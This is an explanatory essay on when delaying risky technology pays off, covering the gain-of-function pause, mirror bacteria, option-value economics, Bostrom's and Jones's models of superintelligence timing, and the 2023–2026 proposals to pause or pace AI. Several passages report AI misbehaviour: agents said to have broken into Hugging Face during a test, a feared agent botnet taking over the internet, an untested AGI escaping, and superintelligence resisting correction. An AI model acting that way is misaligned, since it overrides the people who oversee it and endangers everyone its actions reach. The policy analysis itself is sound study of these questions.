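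Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said later that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that his agency had allowed ten of them to restart, five on flu and five on MERS. The pause did not cover work funded with private or foreign money. Its scope also depended on what counted as gain of function. In 2016 NIH staff questioned a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, then decided that the pause did not apply, provided the researchers stopped if an altered virus grew much faster than the original.

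The government used the pause to commission a risk assessment of about a thousand pages from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. The consultancy found that only a small part of the research added much risk, but it had very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so its accident estimates were unreliable. The pause ended in December 2017 because the government had a new review procedure ready, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. By 2021 the review committee had examined only three projects, which suggests either that few dangerous projects existed or that funders were referring few of them.

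A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order called for that policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one. Laboratories faced a second stop, again with little agreement on which experiments it covered.

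The benefits of both the pause and the research are hard to measure. The paused projects caused no pandemic, but the chance that they would have caused one in those three years was presumably small anyway. Supporters say the research helps them recognise dangerous strains in nature, and critics answer that safer experiments could provide most of this information. The three-year delay did not settle the dispute, because hardly anybody collected the accident data that the assessment had found missing.

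### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed molecules, some of which chemists can already make.

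In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues, 38 scientists from several fields, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They explain how a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body almost unnoticed. The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and it has to cut up foreign proteins to respond strongly to them, but its enzymes cut mirror proteins badly or not at all. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and it could live on simple nutrients that have no mirror form, such as glycerol. It might therefore spread through soil and water and infect many species of plants and animals.

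"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in Science in 2024, concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. It asked funders to refuse support for such work but favored continued research on single mirror molecules, which may yield long-lasting drugs. It estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

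Some of the signatories gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant to work towards a mirror cell but abandoned the goal after talking to specialists in immunology and biosecurity. The call came from discussions between people who knew how to build the organism and people who knew what it might do, not from an accident. Nobody had such discussions about CFCs in 1930.

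Scientists discussed the proposal at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium the same year. The recommendation has no end date and is not legally binding. Holding back means giving up little for now, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium and the most promising medical uses don't require one.

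The unilateralist's curse will matter more as the work gets easier. Few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell today, and most of them depend on funders who can refuse. The harder dispute is over how close other research may come to making one. In 2022 a Chinese team under Ting Zhu built a mirror enzyme that can make the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. A complete mirror ribosome would let chemists produce mirror drugs cheaply, but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

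## When waiting is worth its cost

The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and settled very little, because hardly anyone used the time to find out how often laboratories have accidents. The Asilomar moratorium was much shorter, and biologists got most of their useful evidence after it ended. Economists have worked out that whether such a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on what people can expect to learn.

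### Option value

Suppose a government has to decide whether to license a new technology that is worth 10 units if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 5 per cent, and the harm would be irreversible. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, license only if safe | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 | 8.55 |
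| Wait, learn nothing, license anyway | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 | 3.55 |

Waiting a year is worth nearly twice as much as licensing now if the government learns the truth in that time, but less than licensing now if it learns nothing. Learning the truth adds 5 units to the value of waiting, which is the average harm that the knowledge lets the government avoid. Most real delays fall between these two cases. If the chance of learning the truth during the year is *q*, waiting is worth 3.55 + 5*q*, which is more than licensing now when *q* is above 19 per cent.

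Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a redwood forest that a government could preserve or open to logging. If the government preserves the forest now, it can still allow logging later, but nobody can put back a forest once it is cut down. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who compares only average benefits will clear too much land, even if he doesn't mind risk, because he ignores the value of being able to act on later information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

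The case for waiting largely disappears if licensing can be reversed. If the government could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 5 units, licensing now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, which is more than waiting is worth even when it reveals whether the technology is harmful.

Sometimes people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale settles the question within a year, does a tenth of the harm, and brings no benefit. The trial is then worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 10 = 8.05, almost as much as learning without any danger. Biologists did roughly this when they resumed work under safeguards after Asilomar. But a trial is useful only if a small test does little harm. A few escaped mirror bacteria might multiply until they did as much damage as a large release.

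Cass Sunstein says the strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis, but he accepts one based on option value. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". Under it, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should take precautions that preserve the option to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) compares this to buying land with gold under it when mining is still too expensive. The buyer may never dig, but can do so if the cost falls. Similarly, regulators may find later that their precautions weren't needed.

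This principle gives a regulator a way to work out what a precaution is worth, which the Rio and Wingspread wordings do not. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives, but nobody can tell whether the premium is too high without some idea of the chance of harm and the chance of learning.

Sunstein points out that, because time runs only one way, every loss is irreversible in a sense. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. He therefore distinguishes two meanings of irreversible harm. One is a harm that removes options that would have been useful later, as with climate change. The other is a loss that differs in kind from anything that could make up for it, as when a species dies out. Human extinction would be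 irreversible in both ways, but so is the death of a patient waiting for a cure.

### When expecting to learn justifies caution

The prospect of learning can only make waiting more attractive in the licensing example, but Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000) that in other cases it can make waiting less attractive. They modeled people who use something, such as a fuel whose exhaust builds up in the air, that may later do damage in proportion to the total amount used. People decide how much to use today, scientists then learn more about the damage, and people decide again.

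The prospect of better science gives people reasons to use more of a risky technology today and reasons to use less. They can cut back later if the news is bad, so they face less danger overall and have less reason to hold back now. But bad news would force them to cut back sharply, and people who dislike that will use less today to leave themselves more room later.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion (how much they dislike uncertainty) and their prudence (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save). If *u* is the benefit from consuming an amount *c*, economists measure risk aversion as −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence as −*u*‴/*u*″. Gollier and his co-authors found that, for a broad family of preferences, expecting to learn more later justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

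In the commonest formula for *u*, a number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Risk aversion is then γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition is

γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Many estimates of γ for consumption are 1 or higher. On those estimates, expecting to learn is a reason to hold back less today, at least if people can make up for past use by cutting back later. If they can't, option value is a reason for more caution. Climate policy has long involved a version of this dispute. Sunstein cites a 2000 calculation by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that putting off emission cuts for ten years would lose a "trivially small" amount. He thinks the wait could be expensive because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries.

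Governments can let a technology spread gradually instead of allowing it everywhere or nowhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models gradual use of a new technology, such as generative AI, that makes many industries more productive but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't go back to their old methods. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous should fall to about 1.8 per cent.

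The best policy in this model is to start slowly, with the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and speed up as confidence grows. If the damage from a disaster is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage while people are still learning about the risk. Companies adopt the technology too fast when they don't pay for all the damage. Taxing every industry at the same rate helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries.

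Quiet years are good evidence only if a disaster would show itself quickly. The harm from CFCs and asbestos often took decades to appear.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Regulators could easily have changed the car in those years, but they would not have known what to change to prevent the later harms.

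Collingridge's answer was to make technologies easier to correct. He advised governments to prefer designs they can alter or abandon cheaply, and to avoid depending on any one of them. Unlike a moratorium, this approach doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. It is hard to apply to superintelligence if, as some people fear, such a system would resist correction.

### Counting future people, or only people now alive

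In the licensing example, a year's delay meant a loss of 1 unit. Estimates of how long it is worth delaying superintelligence for a given gain in safety differ by a factor of millions, mainly because people disagree about whose lives to count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying technology is hugely wasteful if we count everybody who might ever live, because the stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of people. But extinction would be much worse, since it would lose all of those people and not just the ones who might have lived during the delay. The available resources should last for billions of years, and ten million years is less than 1 per cent of that. He therefore concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

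Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the calculation for people now alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting evaluation. An impersonal evaluation also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might find treatments for disease and ageing.

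His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30, so people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everybody's chance at that level, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

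(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everybody has only a 1 per cent chance of bringing such long lives, and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. The average after a safe launch is then about 54 years, and the formula still justifies a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone for a small chance of an enormous reward, much as in Pascal's argument. A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online made a similar point, that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on tiny chances of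 immortality.

### How long to wait

Superintelligence would be safer to launch later if researchers make progress on controlling it. In Bostrom's next model, people have a constant yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₀ = 1/40, and a much smaller one afterwards, *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The chance *p* that the launch kills everybody shrinks at a steady rate λ as safety research continues. A launch after *t* years gives the average person this many years of life:

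(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should wait until *p* has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ)

If safety research makes no progress, λ is zero and the formula again gives 97 per cent. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3.4 per cent.

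Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of research would reduce it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay would also lower the share of people who survive by about 2 points. These effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months.

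The table gives some of Bostrom's results. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of life only | Wait 8 months | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 3.9 years |
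| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 3.6 years |

The worthwhile delay is often short when safety research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research soon makes a launch fairly safe, and slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait. The longest delays are worthwhile when research moves at a moderate pace, especially if the risk starts high.

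Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lowers the simple limit on acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because an average of 1,400 more years is then worth only about 33 years today, and an average of 40 more years is worth about 18. The 97 per cent figure in Bostrom's paper therefore depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again, to about 72 per cent. If it is good enough, discounting even favours an earlier launch, since impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

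Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and the last row of the table accounts for this. Bostrom uses the same kind of formula that Gollier and his co-authors used for consumption, setting γ at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. The change lengthens the delays moderately.

Even in the cautious versions, the risk at launch is large. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal wait under the model in the last row is 8.4 years, and the launch then has about a 21 per cent chance of killing everybody.

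The best date also depends on age. For a sick or very old person with 5 years left, the formula for *p** with a 10 per cent yearly improvement gives about 65 per cent, so she would gain from a launch far more dangerous than most people would accept. For a child with 75 years left, it gives about 11 per cent. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks people have had a full life by about 70 would reach the opposite conclusion. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old people value living longer highly. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

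### Why the model favours a late pause

The models so far assume that safety research goes at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 per cent a year for five years, and finally 2 per cent a year. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years, whereas at a steady 5 per cent a year halving it would take more than 13 years.

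The best pause is therefore often 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. In one case, AGI arrives in five years, the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research cuts it by 5 per cent a year until then. In the model, the best pause after AGI arrives is then 1.3 years. It is about nine months if today's risk is 20 per cent, and five years if today's risk is 95 per cent.

If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would often be to build it sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same case with a 50 per cent risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. By my reckoning from the rates above, this would bring the launch forward by five years and raise the chance of disaster from about 20 per cent to about 26 per cent.

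The advice depends on these assumed rates. They are plausible, since it is hard to test a system that doesn't exist. But Bostrom's basic model also assumes that AI is dangerous only at launch, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If an untested AGI could escape or do serious damage while researchers were studying it, the months after its arrival would be dangerous as well as useful. Bostrom partly allows for this by doubling the yearly death rate after AGI arrives, which shortens some of the pauses. If AGI arrives in five years and today's risk is 20 per cent, the best pause falls from about nine months to under four, but if today's risk is 50 per cent, it stays at 1.3 years.

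However, a doubled death rate doesn't properly represent the danger from AGI itself. Ordinary deaths are a reason to build it sooner, because people die while they wait, but the chance that an unfinished system might kill everyone is a reason to delay.

If a cure for ageing arrived before superintelligence, people could wait much longer for it, because they would expect to stay healthy for centuries anyway. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. People could therefore reduce the risk of dying during a delay by funding research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence.

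In Bostrom's last model, the system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the developer can launch after good results and wait after bad ones. If AGI arrives in five years, the best fixed pause without tests is 1.3 years. With tests, the average pause is 3.2 years and the risk at launch falls from about 20 to 17 per cent. In another case, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk slightly.

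As in the licensing example, the option to launch or wait has value because new information can change the decision. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company that would launch regardless of the results is like the government that waits a year, learns nothing and licenses anyway.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a planner who chooses how many years to run AI before switching it off and keeping the income gained so far. Each year it runs, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

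The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That ratio is 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they enjoy each year more and gain less from each extra purchase. How fast it rises depends on γ.

With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which income has grown. Income therefore has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries an extinction risk of about 33 per cent. With γ = 2, the value is 7 times the growth factor, minus 1. Income then has to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

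A small change in an assumption about how people value money thus reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in twenty-three. When γ is 2, the benefit from a year of life in this formula can never rise above 7, compared with 6 today, so even unlimited riches wouldn't justify a risk above one in seven.

Longer life changes this result, because a second century of life is worth a lot even to someone who already has everything money can buy. If unlimited riches came with a doubled lifespan, a risk of up to 57 per cent would be acceptable under the same formula. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner also accepts much more risk when AI reduces deaths. Jones's results are therefore more cautious than Bostrom's mostly because of differences in whether AI would mainly make people richer or also make them live much longer.

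Bostrom also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth might be good for future generations too. Richer societies spend more on safety, so growing quickly could shorten the dangerous period in which people can build terrible weapons but can't yet afford good protection. An impersonal evaluation favours whatever gives humanity the best chance of surviving, and if Aschenbrenner is right, that isn't always delay.

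### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has influenced his thinking on AI more than almost anyone else, but he calls the support for speeding up AI in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". His three main objections concern future people, what present people want, and consent.

The calculation gives no weight to anybody not yet born, though Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that they matter enormously. A rough calculation shows how sensitive the result is to this. Suppose that without superintelligence 8 billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years. That is a million years of life for each person alive today. If those years count for only 1 per cent as much as the years of present people, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent. If they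 count equally, it falls to about 0.14 per cent. (This assumes that holding back carries no risk of extinction and that superintelligence wouldn't improve later lives. Relaxing either assumption would raise the limit.)

Bostrom replied to similar complaints from online readers that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He also thinks it is closer than the impersonal view to how governments behave, because they spend much more on present citizens than on preventing climate change. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The reader thought most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

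The evidence on ordinary opinion is mixed. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported that most people did not see extinction as uniquely bad when simply asked about it, but most did when the researchers told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good.

Häggström's objection about preferences applies even if only present people count. Bostrom measures what is good for people mainly in years of healthy life, but people also want other things, such as the survival of humanity. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers that people care about their relatives, but thinks this roughly cancels out, since grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents'.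 But concern for people who don't exist yet can't cancel out this way, because they have no preferences to set against those of the living.

Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The need for consent weakens the comparison with surgery, because a patient accepts a risk to herself, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Bostrom says that his analysis is about the consequences of each choice and can be useful whoever makes the decision. It is reasonable to separate these questions, but it means that even a correct calculation wouldn't give a company the right to act on it.

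Häggström suspects that Bostrom's caveats let him deny responsibility for a conclusion that others will use to justify rushing. Bostrom admits that people may quote the paper this way. In the PDF, he writes that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the online version he writes "plausible". Given the results on discounting, "plausible" is the better word.

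Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy on their own, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence. A badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or last so long that it became a permanent ban. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be sudden and more dangerous. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, which needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, so the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model would require the leader's rivals to stop as well.

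## The dispute over slowing the development of advanced AI

Bostrom's models assume that people could choose when to launch superintelligence. Proposals for AI companies to slow down differ in what would stop, for how long, and what would end the slowdown.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | For how long | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, while laboratories wrote shared safety rules |
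| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Draft treaty, late 2025 | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence | No date | A safe way to build it |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Development of superintelligence, by international deal | Until about 2040 | High confidence in how to build it safely |
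| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None given | None given |
| Dario Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Gains in capability that outrun safety work | Perhaps a year or two | Evidence of safety at each checkpoint |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past set thresholds | No date | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each threshold |

### What each proposal would do

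The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but no leading company paused.

The institute's statement of October 2025 was narrower, calling for a ban only on developing superintelligence. Companies could go on selling and improving ordinary AI products. Bengio signed it too, as did the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The ban would be hard to enforce, because nobody knows how far a given model is from superintelligence until somebody trains a better one.

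The treaty's drafters tried to avoid this problem by limiting something that inspectors can count. A coalition led by the United States and China would track advanced chips and cap the computation used to train a model. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which is much harder to inspect. The drafters admit that their treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, end America's lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

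In *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, countries reach an agreement before they seriously regulate their own companies. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. It defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. Signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked governments to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Developing these tools would cost little, and governments can't choose to slow AI down if nobody has worked out how.

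Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with almost as much access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his possible checkpoints, at which a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or be used. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had described a similar scheme earlier. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer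 and the other companies in the scheme would pause until they had suitable precautions.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt, that the law would cover only the leading companies, and that Amodei gave no figures for the capability thresholds.

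Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, which could rise as confidence in safety grows. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think that the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

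(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A company can calculate perplexity exactly, but much of the recent improvement in AI agents comes from training them by trial and error on tasks, which can make them better at hacking without making them better at predicting text. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

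The AI Futures Project proposes capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a company's argument that its model is safe, but a cap would also slow harmless research.

### Surprise or a known danger

The signatories of the 2023 letter based much of their case on the possibility of unforeseen results. They wrote that laboratories were building systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The dangers they listed, such as a flood of propaganda and the loss of control over civilisation, had not yet happened. The superintelligence statement is closer to the strong precautionary principle. It concerns a foreseen harm whose mechanism experts dispute, and like the Wingspread wording it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology.

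Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was just as badly behaved but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

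The bad behaviour is documented, but the 6 to 12 months is a forecast by the head of a company with a stake in how people see AI. Some evidence supports his forecast. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told the prime minister that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This would probably satisfy Resnik's moderate version of the precautionary principle, which requires only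 a plausible threat.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei wants to slow down a little when the only sensible thing is to stop. The comparison is persuasive as long as nobody can say where the edge is. But a driver who stops still can't find the edge unless the fog lifts or someone gets out to look, so the case for stopping also needs to explain what people would learn while they waited.

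### Rivals and China

President Trump objects that slowing down would make the United States lose a race. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him rejecting a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei argues similarly against a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

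If American companies slowed down, the pace of Chinese companies would depend on how much they now learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects estimates of the American lead and of how Chinese companies narrow it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, judging by release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the true lead may be about two months longer. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. They also buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies pay full price for it, and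 adopt methods that others have already proven.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but by less than one might expect. If having sixteen times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months, and American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

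These figures support a slowdown much better than a long stop. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would probably catch up within seven to nine months and then continue alone, more slowly because they have fewer chips. The estimates could change quickly. Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasted, the American lead would grow, but holding models back would no longer slow China much.

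The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is too short, whatever its exact length. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland and his colleagues would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

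China may read the offer differently. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. Amodei does want to keep export controls on chips while negotiating. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that he ignores the "security dilemma", in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and lead to an arms race neither wanted. A supporter of export controls could answer that China has more reason to bargain while it is behind.

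Any deal would also need inspectors. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown in the AI race could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. One reason is that satellites can count missile silos, but from outside, a training run looks like any other use of a data centre.

### Stockpiled computing power and the newest models

Nora Belrose, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, made two further objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). One is that companies could keep buying chips during a pause on training. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold each year, a company could train its next model after a two-year pause with 16 times the power of its last. That model would be no more capable than it would have been without the pause, but people would have missed the chance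 to study the models in between and find faults while they were still small.

This objection, often called the overhang objection, is strong against the 2023 letter, whose signatories asked for a pause in training without proposing a limit on what followed. It is weaker against a treaty that tracks chips, or a cap that rises gradually after the pause. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they expected not to be able to use them. But chips last for years, and researchers could keep improving their methods in small experiments, so a pause would need to cover some research as well as large training runs.

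Belrose also objects that researchers make progress on safety by working with capable models, so a pause would slow the work it was meant to help. Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He compares studying the safety of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" for researchers.

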